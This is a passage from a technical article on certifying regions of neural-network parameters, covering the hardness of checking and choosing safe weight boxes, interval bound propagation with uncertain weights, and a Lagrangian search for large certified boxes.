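The maximum is an on/off choice, which solvers represent by a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1. With a number $B$ larger than any value that $|a|$ can take, the four inequalities

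$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le a + B(1-s), \qquad h \le B s$$

force $h = a$ when $s = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $s = 0$.

If the input is uncertain and the weights are fixed, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are plain numbers, so everything apart from the on/off choice is linear. This is a mixed-integer linear program, for which mature solvers exist. If the weights are uncertain, the first constraint is still linear because $x$ is a number, but the last constraint multiplies two unknowns, $w_2$ and $h$, which makes the problem a mixed-integer bilinear program. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) arrives at the same kind of program when bounding how far tampered training data could move a network's weights. In a deeper network, each layer multiplies again, so a weight in the first layer can end up multiplied by one weight from every later layer.

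For a single example, the product can be removed. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights are intervals. Because $h$ is never negative, saying that $o = w_2 h$ for some $w_2$ between $L$ and $U$ is the same as saying that

$$L h \le o \le U h .$$

Both inequalities are now linear and no longer contain the weight. They proved that this encoding is exact for each layer. It requires each connection's weight to vary independently, so it covers only one example at a time and only networks in which no two connections share a weight. For such networks, it would also answer Wurm's open question. Mixed-integer linear programming is in NP, so the check without weight sharing could not be $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard unless NP equals $\exists\mathbb{R}$.

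The products of unknown parameters return when there are several examples. Suppose training sets $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 1, and the box lets $w_1$ range from 0.9 to 1.1 and $w_2$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The task has two examples: on $x = 1$ the output must be at least 0.8, and on $x = 2$ it must be at most 2.4. The outputs are $w_1 w_2$ and $2 w_1 w_2$, so the first example fails when $w_1 w_2$ is below 0.8 and the second when it is above 1.2. No model fails both, so the worst error rate in the box is 50%. If we eliminate $w_2$ from each example separately, the first can use $w_2 = 0.5$ while the second uses $w_2 = 1.5$. Both then fail, and the computed worst case is 100%. An exact encoding has to keep $w_2$ as one unknown that appears in both products.

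Several examples can also replace the weight sharing in Wurm's proof. Suppose a weight $q$ multiplies a unit whose value depends on the input. If that value is another uncertain weight $p$ on one example and 1 on a second, the outputs are $pq$ and $q$, even though the network uses $q$ only once. This suggests that the check is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard for ordinary networks too, at least for some scores. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), it is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete to decide whether any weights bring the total training error on a dataset below a threshold, even for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. This does not directly imply that the check is hard, because training means finding good weights anywhere, while the inner problem is to find bad weights in a box.

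These difficulties grow with the size of the network and the number of examples. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input values, but a fully connected layer from these pixels to 100 hidden units has 78,400 weights, a hundred times as many unknowns. An exact encoding also needs a copy of the network for every example, because a unit can be on for one example and off for another. With 1,000 examples, the 100 hidden units require up to 100,000 on/off choices. Even far smaller problems without products of unknowns can be too hard for a commercial solver. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried to encode a fixed-weight network for aircraft collision avoidance, with six hidden layers of 50 units, over a region of inputs. The solver did not return an answer until they merged units to make the network smaller. Solvers and computers have improved since 2020, but 300 units is very few by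 present standards.

### The easy case: a linear layer on frozen features

The difficulty largely disappears when only the last layer can change. The rest of the network then turns each input into a fixed list of features $z$, and the last layer gives class $j$ the score $W_j \cdot z$, where $W_j$ is that class's list of weights. A bias can be treated as one more weight, whose feature is always 1. The model predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of the right class $y$ over a wrong class $j$ is $(W_y - W_j)\cdot z$, and the prediction is correct if this margin is positive for every wrong class.

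Let the box allow each weight $W_{jk}$ to move by at most $R_{jk}$ in either direction. The worst case moves every weight of the right class so as to lower its score, and every weight of the wrong class so as to raise that class's score. The first kind of move costs $R_{yk}|z_k|$ for feature $k$, and the second costs $R_{jk}|z_k|$. The smallest margin in the box is therefore

$$(W_y - W_j)\cdot z \;-\; \sum_k (R_{yk} + R_{jk})\,|z_k| .$$

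For example, let $z = (2, -1)$, $W_y = (1, 0)$ and $W_j = (0.2, 0.6)$. The trained margin is 2.2. If every weight can move by 0.3, the margin can fall by at most $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, to 0.4, so the prediction is still safe. If every weight can move by 0.4, the margin can fall to $-0.2$, and some model in the box gets this example wrong.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper limits through a network layer by layer, gives the same value. It computes the lowest possible score of the right class and the highest possible score of the wrong one, and their difference is the formula above. IBP generally loses precision when two quantities depend on the same unknown, because it treats them as independent. The scores here are independent because no two classes share a weight. All the wrong classes can also reach their highest scores at the same time, so for each example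 IBP is exact for losses that depend on all the scores, such as cross-entropy. The calculation takes little more time than running the layer.

This special case has practical uses. In their language model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a linear layer that classifies texts from frozen embeddings, which are lists of features that a language model computes. The formula doesn't apply if an earlier layer can change, because the features are then uncertain too.

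### One model has to fail many examples at once

Even for a linear layer, exact answers for individual examples don't give the exact worst error rate, because the worst weights for one example may be good weights for another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding each example separately and averaging the results. This is sound because

$$\max_{\theta' \in T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\theta', x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\theta' \in T} \phi(\theta', x_i, y_i) .$$

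For a linear layer, the right-hand side is easy to compute, but computing the left-hand side, the true worst case, is a hard combinatorial problem.

To see why, take two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and let $w$ be the difference between their weight lists. The model gets example $i$ wrong when $y_i\, w \cdot z_i < 0$. If we define $u_i = -y_i z_i$, this condition becomes $w \cdot u_i > 0$, so $u_i$ lies on the side of a plane through the origin that $w$ points toward. Finding the weights that misclassify the most examples means turning the plane until as many points $u_i$ as possible are on that side. Geometers call this the densest hemisphere problem, since only the direction of each point matters and we can place all the points on a sphere.

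*The Best Ways to Slice a Polytope* (2023) recounts Johnson and Preparata's classic 1978 result that the problem is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of features. One such algorithm tries every plane through a set of $d$ points, where $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 examples and 10 features, there are already about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ such sets, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features.

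Approximating the densest hemisphere is also hard. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019), which uses the densest hemisphere to work out how a campaign could win over the most people, shows this using earlier work on learning. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast method can always distinguish cases where some hemisphere contains nearly all the points from cases where no hemisphere contains much more than half. Any plane through the origin that avoids the points has at least half of them on one side, so in the worst case a fast method can guarantee almost nothing beyond half.

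We can add a trained model and a box to the densest hemisphere problem. We give each example one more feature, equal to its label times a tiny positive number, and the weight on this feature stays close to 1 throughout the box. All other weights are 0 in the trained model and can move between $-1$ and 1. The trained model then gets every example right by a tiny margin. If the tiny number is small enough, then for any group of points that fits in a hemisphere, some model in the box still gets the whole group wrong. We then add examples that every model in the box gets right, until the original ones make up 15% of the dataset. The worst error rate in the box is now either almost 15% or not much more than 7.5%, and telling these cases apart is as hard as before. With a limit of 10%, the region is unsafe in the first case and safe in the second.

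The problem becomes easier if only clear failures count. A point is clearly inside a hemisphere if it lies inside it and more than a chosen distance $\mu$ from its boundary plane. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* also describes an algorithm that finds a hemisphere containing at least as many points as any hemisphere has clearly inside it. For each fixed $\mu$, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the time can grow very quickly as $\mu$ shrinks. It searches all directions, so it may return weights outside the box.

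## Why is choosing the best region harder than checking one?

Checking a single region is already NP-hard, and finding the best one may take many checks. The number of checks and the difficulty of comparing regions depend on the shapes we allow.

### The largest region of any shape

When the region can have any shape, the maximal LID is $C$, the connected piece of the safe set that contains $\theta$.

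Identifying $C$ is easy because joining two LIDs always gives another LID. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) uses the same property for regions of inputs, to certify pieces separately and join them without a new proof. If a region can have any shape, adding one safe piece never rules out another, so there is no need to choose between them.

The safe set $C$ is hard to use, and even its volume is hard to compute exactly. Take a linear model with $n$ weights between 0 and 1 and a specification that requires $a \cdot w \le b$ for a single list $a$ of non-negative numbers. The safe set is then a cube with one flat cut through it. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, recounts a 1988 result by Dyer and Frieze that computing the exact volume of such a shape is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting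 the assignments that make a logical formula true, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. Approximating the volume is much easier. A deterministic algorithm can get within any chosen percentage in polynomial time for this shape, and a randomised one can do so for convex sets in general.

The safe set of a neural network is usually not convex. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) considers a box of possible changes to a network's parameters and an input whose classification should stay the same under all of them. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact share of the box in which the classification stays the same.

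A developer could work without the volume but would still need to project onto $C$, which means finding the acceptable model nearest to a proposed one. That search is also hard. With several tasks, the model has to lie in the safe set of each. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, studied an ideal learner that always finds such a model. Finding a point that two sets share is at least as hard as deciding whether they share one. Knoblauch et al. conclude that the learner's problem is NP-hard if the tasks can produce every polytope (a shape with flat faces) as a safe set.

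Their example, a linear model whose error on each data point must be at most $\varepsilon$, is easier than they suggest. Each data point contributes two linear inequalities, so a linear program over both tasks' inequalities quickly finds a shared point or proves that none exists. For neural networks, the conclusion holds for another reason. If the first task accepts all parameters, the question is whether any parameters satisfy the second task. This is the training problem, which is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete for the fully connected networks mentioned in the previous section.

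Knoblauch and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the ideal learner needs perfect memory, meaning it must be able to recover at least one representative of every kind of solution that the earlier tasks have not ruled out. A certified box stores far less, only two numbers per parameter, and all the safe models outside it are lost.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* says it uses boxes because intersecting arbitrary regions is hard, and that boxes bring continual learning back to polynomial time. To intersect two boxes, we take the higher of the two lower ends and the lower of the two upper ends for each parameter. The volume of a box is the product of its widths, and projecting onto it means clipping each parameter to its interval. But all of these operations require boxes that have already been chosen.

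### Boxes with one radius

Suppose every parameter can move by up to the same amount $r$ in either direction. Increasing $r$ adds points to the box and removes none, so the worst score can only rise or stay the same. Any radius smaller than a safe one is therefore also safe. This lets us find the largest safe radius by bisection, which checks the midpoint of the remaining range and discards half of it.

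In the two-weight example, where the output $w_1 w_2$ must be at least 0.5 and both trained weights are 1, a radius of 0 is safe and a radius of 1 is not. The first five checks are:

| Radius | Lowest output in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | unsafe |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | safe |
| 0.375 | 0.39 | unsafe |
| 0.3125 | 0.47 | unsafe |
| 0.28125 | 0.52 | safe |

The answer must lie between 0.28125 and 0.3125, and the exact value is about 0.293. For boxes of inputs that grow equally on all sides, Uddin and colleagues prove that bisection needs at most $2 + \lceil \log_2(\varepsilon_{\max}/\tau) \rceil$ checks, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest radius considered and $\tau$ is the precision. A precision of one thousandth of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ takes at most 12 checks, however many dimensions the box has. If the solver runs out of time on a check, they count that radius as unsafe,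 so the final radius may be too small but is still proven safe.

Bisection also works when the widths differ, as long as their proportions are fixed in advance. If parameter $i$ can move by $r s_i$ for given numbers $s_i$, the only unknown is $r$. The general problem is hard because we must also choose the proportions.

### A width for each parameter

Each weight can also have its own half-width. In the two-weight example, the centred box with half-widths $(r_1, r_2)$ is safe when $(1 - r_1)(1 - r_2) \ge 0.5$. The half-widths $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(0.293, 0.293)$ all reach this limit, so widening any of these boxes would make it unsafe. Their areas are 0, 0 and 0.34. If we widen the first weight's range as far as possible before widening the second's, we get $(0.5, 0)$, and the second weight can't vary.

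Joining the boxes doesn't help, although joining regions of arbitrary shape did. The union of the first two boxes is a cross, and the smallest box around it has half-widths $(0.5, 0.5)$. That box is unsafe because the output at its lower left corner is 0.25.

A safe box is maximal if no other safe box contains it, but a maximal box may be far from the largest. Research on explaining model decisions makes the same distinction. There, an explanation is a set of input features that, when fixed, guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. *FAME* (2026) calls an explanation minimal if removing any of its features would break the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. In one of the paper's examples, features 2 and 3 together form a minimal explanation, although feature 1 alone is also an explanation.

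The choice can be easy even when there are many maximal boxes. The two-weight example has infinitely many, and a short calculation still found the best one. It helps that the safe set there is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) describes an algorithm that finds the largest box in a convex set in higher dimensions. This covers a linear layer on frozen features if the specification requires the layer to get every example right, because the smallest margin falls linearly as the box's widths grow. If the specification allows 10% errors, the best box depends on which examples we allow the layer to get wrong, and the safe set is generally no longer convex.

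Without convexity, choosing the best region can be hard even when checking each one is easy. Suppose we have $n$ forbidden points in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and want the largest box that has one corner at the origin and contains none of them. Checking a proposed box takes only $nd$ comparisons, but Gnewuch, Srivastav and Winzen (2009) proved that finding the largest one is NP-hard. *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension* (Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues, 2011) shows that, under standard assumptions, the exponent of $n$ in the running time must grow in proportion to $d$.

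The proof uses the same trade-off as the two-weight example. It groups the dimensions into pairs. Within each pair, the forbidden points leave a choice between several rectangles of equal area, from wide and low to narrow and tall. Each rectangle stands for a node in a network. Further forbidden points rule out combining rectangles from different pairs if their nodes aren't linked. A large empty box exists only if the network contains a group of nodes that are all linked to each other, and finding such a group is a classic hard problem.

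We can turn this into a problem about parameters. For forbidden points $q$, let the score of a model with weights $w$ be

$$U(w) = \max_{q}\, \min_{i}\, (w_i - q_i).$$

A ReLU network can compute this, because $\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Set the trained weights and the threshold to 0, and consider boxes centred on the trained weights with half-widths $r_i \le 1$. Raising a weight never lowers $U$, so the worst point of a box is its upper corner $r$, and checking the box takes one run of the network. The box is safe when every forbidden point $q$ has some coordinate with $q_i \ge r_i$, meaning that the box from the origin to $r$ contains no forbidden point in the sense used above. The safe box has volume $2^d \prod_i r_i$, so the largest safe box gives the largest empty box. The outer problem is therefore NP-hard even if the inner problem takes almost no computation.

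Finding even a nearly optimal box is hard. Under a standard assumption, Giannopoulos and colleagues rule out any polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a factor of $2^n$ of the largest volume. Halving every width of a box in $d$ dimensions already divides its volume by $2^d$, but $n$ is much larger than $d$ in their construction, so allowing for this effect wouldn't make the guarantee achievable. The requirement that the box contain a given point matters. Without it, *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (2009) gives an approximation algorithm that is fast in few dimensions.

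Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion for methods that learn about a model only by running it at individual points. They want the largest box of inputs in which a simple model agrees with a complex one. In the worst case, finding a box within a fixed factor of the largest takes on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ runs, where $D$ is the number of input variables. That is 252 for 10 variables and about 155 million for 30. The number is so large because there can be many large boxes that overlap very little, so a test in one gives no information about the others. A method that also reads the model's weights could in principle do better.

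### There exists a region such that for all points

When both levels are hard, the outer problem moves up a complexity class. Let us ask whether there is a safe region of size at least $V$:

$$\exists\, \alpha \text{ with } |T(\alpha)| \ge V \text{ such that } \forall\, \theta' \in T(\alpha): \; \hat\phi(\theta') \le \delta .$$

A problem in NP asks whether there is a solution that we can check quickly. Here, checking a candidate region means answering a question about all its points. The class for questions of this form is $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains the problems that would be in NP if we could answer any NP question in one step. Our question belongs to this class if we store the parameters with a fixed number of bits and the box by its endpoints.

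Most researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ is larger than NP. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) notes that, if so, no mixed-integer program of polynomial size can describe a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem. The programs that check a single box would then not extend to choosing the best one without exceeding polynomial size.

Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training, meaning finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust, is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete even for a single input (Theorem 3.7). A network is robust on an input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. Their proof uses the problem of deciding, for a logical formula with two groups of variables, whether some setting of the first group gives the formula the same value for all settings of the second. They build a network that computes the formula, with the first group as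 its parameters and the second as its inputs. Attacking a trained network is only NP-complete, so robust training is harder than attack if NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ differ.

This theorem is about choosing one parameter vector for which a condition holds for all inputs. In our problem, we choose a region, and the condition must hold for all parameters in it.

For regions of inputs, a proof exists. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Given one input, they ask for the smallest set of features that guarantees its class when we fix them. This is the same as choosing the largest number of features that can vary freely, so it selects a region around the given input. They compared three types of model:

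| Model | Checking one choice of free features | Finding the largest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

For the linear classifier, both steps are easy. For the other two, finding the largest region is one level harder than checking a region.

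The result for ReLU networks also holds for boxes of parameters. Take a classifier with $n$ features and one of its inputs. We build a network whose only input is always 1, with $n$ adjustable weights between 0 and 1, all of which are 0 in the trained model. Weight $a$ controls feature $a$ of the original classifier. The feature keeps its value if the weight is at most $\eta/2$, for a tiny number $\eta$, and flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 if the weight is at least $\eta$. For weights in between, we subtract a penalty from the score so that the score never exceeds its value at the nearest on/off setting. The specification requires the predicted class to stay the same as for the original input.

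Every weight can now safely have an interval of width $\eta/2$. A group of weights can all have the full interval from 0 to 1 if no combination of flips to their features changes the class. With $\eta = 2^{-n}$, giving one more weight the full interval increases the volume more than any adjustment of the narrow intervals can. The largest box therefore gives as many weights as possible the full interval, and finding it is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard even for a single example.

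*On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) shows that bi-level linear programs with integer variables are also $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even when the number of outer variables is fixed. The single radius is easy to find because making a box larger can never make it safer, rather than because there is only one outer variable.

These too are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to handle, but the little practical evidence available suggests that the gap is real. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that existing methods can compute optimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger models, they find explanations that are valid but not necessarily optimal. Marro and Lombardi also point out that logical problems with the "exists, for all" structure are much harder to solve in practice than those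 that only require deciding whether a solution exists.

### Why the usual methods overshoot

We can solve the inner problem approximately, by gradient ascent on the score, and shrink the region when the search finds a bad point, but the largest region that passes this test may be unsafe. The search can understate the worst score but never overstate it, so every safe region passes, and so do some unsafe ones. The largest region that passes is therefore at least as large as the largest safe one, and if it is larger, it must be unsafe.

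Gradient ascent can pass an unsafe interval even when the model has only one adjustable weight $w$ between 0 and 1. In one example, the trained value is 0, and the score is flat and acceptable except for a peak at $w = 0.305$, which lifts it above the threshold between 0.30 and 0.31. Three ReLUs are enough to make such a peak. The largest safe interval containing the trained value is $[0, 0.30]$. But the gradient at the trained value is zero, so gradient ascent from there never moves, and the interval $[0,1]$ passes. Ten random starting points in $[0,1]$ would all miss the peak about 90% of the time.

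When the region is fixed, the search makes this mistake only if the region happens to contain a pocket of bad points that is hard to find. The outer problem makes the mistake more likely because it compares many regions and keeps the largest one that passes. A region with an overlooked pocket can be larger than any safe region, so it tends to be chosen.

Uddin and colleagues constructed a peak like this over a network's inputs. They edited a small network to remove a skill and tested it on a grid of 40,401 inputs and on 300 random ones. The skill appeared to be gone in every test, but an exact solver found an input where it survived, in a band only 0.0006 wide. They prove that no fixed testing procedure with finitely many queries can rule out such a band, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The argument also covers gradient ascent with fixed starting points, because a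 peak between the points it visits doesn't change the scores or gradients at those points. Such bands can also arise in ordinary training, though they seem to be rare. A search of 80 trained models for each input count from two to five found three cases, all in models with four or five inputs.

Newer bi-level methods avoid solving the inner problem at every step. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, alternate single gradient steps at both levels and prove that the process converges. Their proofs assume that the lower-level objective is convex and that the worst-case objective is concave in the lower-level variables, so that a local solution is also a global one. A neural network's score generally has neither property. Even where the proofs apply, they bound how far the process can be from converging after a given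 number of steps, but they don't show that the region found by then is safe.

The exchange method, which adds one violated constraint at a time, also produces only unsafe candidates until it reaches the optimum. Each round enforces the specification at finitely many relative positions in the box, so it allows every safe box and some unsafe ones. The candidate is the largest allowed box, so it is at least as large as the largest safe box. If the candidate is safe, it is optimal and the method stops.

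The method can try many unsafe candidates before it finds a safe one. In the one-weight example, the first candidate is $[0,1]$, and an exact inner search finds the peak at relative position 0.305. The new constraint requires the score at that relative position to be acceptable, which lowers the upper end to $0.30/0.305 \approx 0.984$. The peak is now at relative position 0.310, and the next constraint lowers the upper end by another 1.6%. The method tries 73 unsafe candidates before it reaches $[0, 0.30]$. Bisection with the same exact search would come within 0.001 of the answer in ten checks.

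We could use a stronger constraint that requires the box to exclude the bad point itself. With one weight, this would bring the upper end below 0.305 in the first round. With $p$ weights, the box can exclude the point by stopping short of it in any one of up to $p$ directions, and we have to choose which. After many rounds, the outer problem is to find the largest box that contains the trained parameters and none of the bad points found so far. This is a version of the empty box problem, which is hard to solve even once. The list of bad points also remains incomplete until an exact check finds no more. If we check with gradient ascent, the method can stop too soon and return an unsafe box.

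## How does a single-level relaxation make the problem solvable?

A search for bad points can miss some, and solving the outer problem then tends to give a region whose bad points were missed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this by replacing the search with a sound bound on the worst score in the region. They restrict the region to a box, compute the bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), and solve the single constrained problem that remains.

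As before, $\alpha$ lists the lower and upper ends of every parameter's interval, $\alpha^L$ and $\alpha^U$. For each example, IBP takes the whole box and returns a number $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ that no model in the box can exceed on that example. The average of these numbers is

$$B(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big),$$

and the relaxed problem is

$$\max_{\alpha}\; |T(\alpha)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(\alpha) \le \delta, \quad \alpha^L \le \theta \le \alpha^U .$$

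Unlike the original constraint, $B(\alpha)$ involves no maximisation over all the models in the box. It is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons, much like a run of the network itself. Software can therefore also compute its gradient, which shows how the bound changes when an interval gets wider.

### Why every feasible box is safe

A box is feasible if it satisfies the constraints of the relaxed problem. To show that every feasible box is safe, we compare $B(\alpha)$ with the true worst score $v(\alpha)$:

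$$v(\alpha) = \max_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \phi(\theta', x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \phi(\theta', x_i, y_i) \;\le\; B(\alpha).$$

The first inequality is the one we used for the linear layer, and the second holds because IBP bounds each example from above. So if $B(\alpha) \le \delta$, then $v(\alpha) \le \delta$. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* uses the same two inequalities to bound the cross-entropy loss over a box.

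Every box that the relaxed problem allows is therefore also allowed in the original problem. The reverse need not hold, because a safe box can have a bound above $\delta$. Both problems maximise the same size, so the relaxed problem's best box may be smaller than the true optimum but can't be larger.

The proof covers every feasible box, not only the largest, so an optimiser can stop early or return a smaller box and the result is still safe as long as it satisfies the constraint. This matters because the relaxed problem can itself be NP-hard. In the empty-box example of the previous section, interval rules for maxima and minima compute the worst score exactly, so finding the largest box is as hard as it was before the relaxation. At least one feasible box always exists, because when every interval has zero width, IBP computes the trained model's own score, which meets the specification by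 assumption.

### Interval bounds when the weights are uncertain

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used IBP for networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. They described each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the values $z$ entering a layer have centres $z_\mu$ and radii $z_r$, then the layer's output $Wz + b$ has centre $W z_\mu + b$ and radius $|W| z_r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix products per layer, so bounding the whole network's output takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

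When the weights are uncertain as well, each layer multiplies two uncertain quantities. We can write the weight matrix as $W = W_\mu + E$, where no entry of $E$ is larger in size than the corresponding radius in $W_r$, and the incoming values as $z = z_\mu + e$, with $e$ limited by $z_r$ in the same way. Multiplying out gives

$$Wz = W_\mu z_\mu + W_\mu e + E z_\mu + E e .$$

The first term is fixed, and the other three can't exceed $|W_\mu| z_r$, $W_r |z_\mu|$ and $W_r z_r$ in size. Every possible value of $Wz$ therefore lies in

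$$W_\mu z_\mu \;\pm\; \big(|W_\mu|\, z_r + W_r\, |z_\mu| + W_r\, z_r\big).$$

An uncertain bias adds its own centre and radius. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this formula, known as Rump's algorithm. It needs four matrix products, so bounding the network for a whole box takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. Grouping two of the terms as $(|W_\mu| + W_r)\, z_r$ would save one product, and *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reports needing about three passes for its own version.

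Between the layers, the network applies an activation function such as ReLU to each value. If the function never decreases, its lowest output comes from the lower end of the interval and its highest from the upper end, so IBP applies the function to both ends. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assume activations of this kind and expect the assumption to exclude little. GELU, which many language models use, violates it because it dips to about $-0.17$ before it rises. An easy fix is to use the value at the low point as the lower limit whenever the interval contains that point.

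Batch normalisation is a more serious obstacle. It rescales the values in a layer using running averages of the data seen in training, and these averages change when training resumes. A bound computed before an update therefore doesn't cover the network after it. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* leaves batch normalisation out of its networks for this reason.

The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities. The probability of the right class $y$ is

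$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}} .$$

The score falls when $z_y$ falls or when any other logit rises. The worst combination within the computed intervals therefore has the lowest logit for the right class and the highest for all the others. Evaluating the score at these logits gives $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$. If no single model in the box produces all of them at once, the bound is loose but still sound.

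### A case in two layers

For example, suppose a small network without biases tells cats from dogs using two input features, both equal to 1 for a particular picture of a cat. One hidden unit has weights $(1, 1)$ and the other $(1, -1)$, each followed by a ReLU. The cat logit uses weights $(1, -1)$ on the hidden values, and the dog logit uses $(0, 1)$. For this picture, the trained network's hidden values are 2 and 0, which give a cat logit of 2 and a dog logit of 0. Each weight can then move by up to 0.1 from its trained value.

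The input is known exactly, so the radius of each hidden unit before the ReLU is $0.1 \times (1 + 1) = 0.2$. The two intervals are $[1.8, 2.2]$ and $[-0.2, 0.2]$, and the ReLU turns the second into $[0, 0.2]$. The hidden values then have centres 2 and 0.1 and radii 0.2 and 0.1.

For the cat logit, the centre is $1 \times 2 - 1 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The radius has three parts:

$$\underbrace{1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.1}_{\text{hidden values}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.1 \times (2 + 0.1)}_{\text{weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.1)}_{\text{both together}} = 0.54 .$$

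The interval for the cat logit is therefore $[1.36, 2.44]$. The same calculation gives the dog logit a centre of 0.1 and a radius of 0.34, so its interval is $[-0.24, 0.44]$. The cat logit is at least 1.36 and the dog logit is at most 0.44, so every model in the box provably classifies the picture correctly.

The bound on the smallest margin is 0.92, while the true value is 1.00. A small error like this can make certification fail. If every weight can move by 0.18, IBP's worst-case logits are 0.79 for cat and 0.85 for dog, so IBP can't certify the box, even though the true margin never falls below 0.20.

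The earlier example with two weights shows what looseness does to the choice of region. There the output $w_1 w_2$ must be at least 0.5, and the largest safe box is $[0.707, 2]^2$, with an area of 1.67. For a box $[a_1, b_1] \times [a_2, b_2]$ with radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, the centre-and-radius formula gives the lower bound

$$w_1 w_2 \;\ge\; a_1 a_2 - 2 r_1 r_2 .$$

The true minimum is $a_1 a_2$, and the extra term $2 r_1 r_2$ is half the area of the box. The relaxed constraint is therefore

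$$\text{area} \le 2 a_1 a_2 - 1 .$$

Since the box must contain the trained weights $(1,1)$, neither interval's lower end can exceed 1, so the area can't exceed 1. The box $[1, 2]^2$ reaches this limit, so it is the largest the relaxation can certify. Its area is 60% of that of the largest safe box. Multiplying the interval ends directly would give the exact minimum here, but the centre-and-radius formula needs only ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly.

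### Searching for a large box

The relaxed problem has no formula for its solution, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues solve it by gradient steps. They combine the size and the constraint in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\,\big(\delta - B(\alpha)\big), \qquad \max_\alpha \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\alpha, \lambda).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a multiplier, sets how heavily $L$ penalises violations of the constraint. If $B(\alpha) > \delta$, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit, so no such box can be a solution. If the constraint holds, the minimum of $L$ over $\lambda$ is $|T(\alpha)|$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The problem again has an inner minimisation, but only over a single number.

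The method alternates between the two variables. It first adjusts $\lambda$ and then moves the ends of the intervals:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \big[\lambda_t + \eta_d\,(B(\alpha_t) - \delta)\big]_+, \qquad \alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta_p\,\big(\nabla |T(\alpha_t)| - \lambda_{t+1} \nabla B(\alpha_t)\big).$$

Here $\eta_d$ and $\eta_p$ are step sizes, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0. The multiplier rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is satisfied with slack. After each step, a projection moves any interval endpoint that has crossed the trained value back to that value, so the box always contains $\theta$.

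Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues print these updates with the opposite signs, which do not fit their max-min problem. As printed, the updates would shrink the box and raise $\lambda$ while the constraint holds. The error is probably only in the text. The experiments use the software library that Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cooper*. That library formulates problems as minimisations, for which descent on the main variables and ascent on the multipliers is correct.

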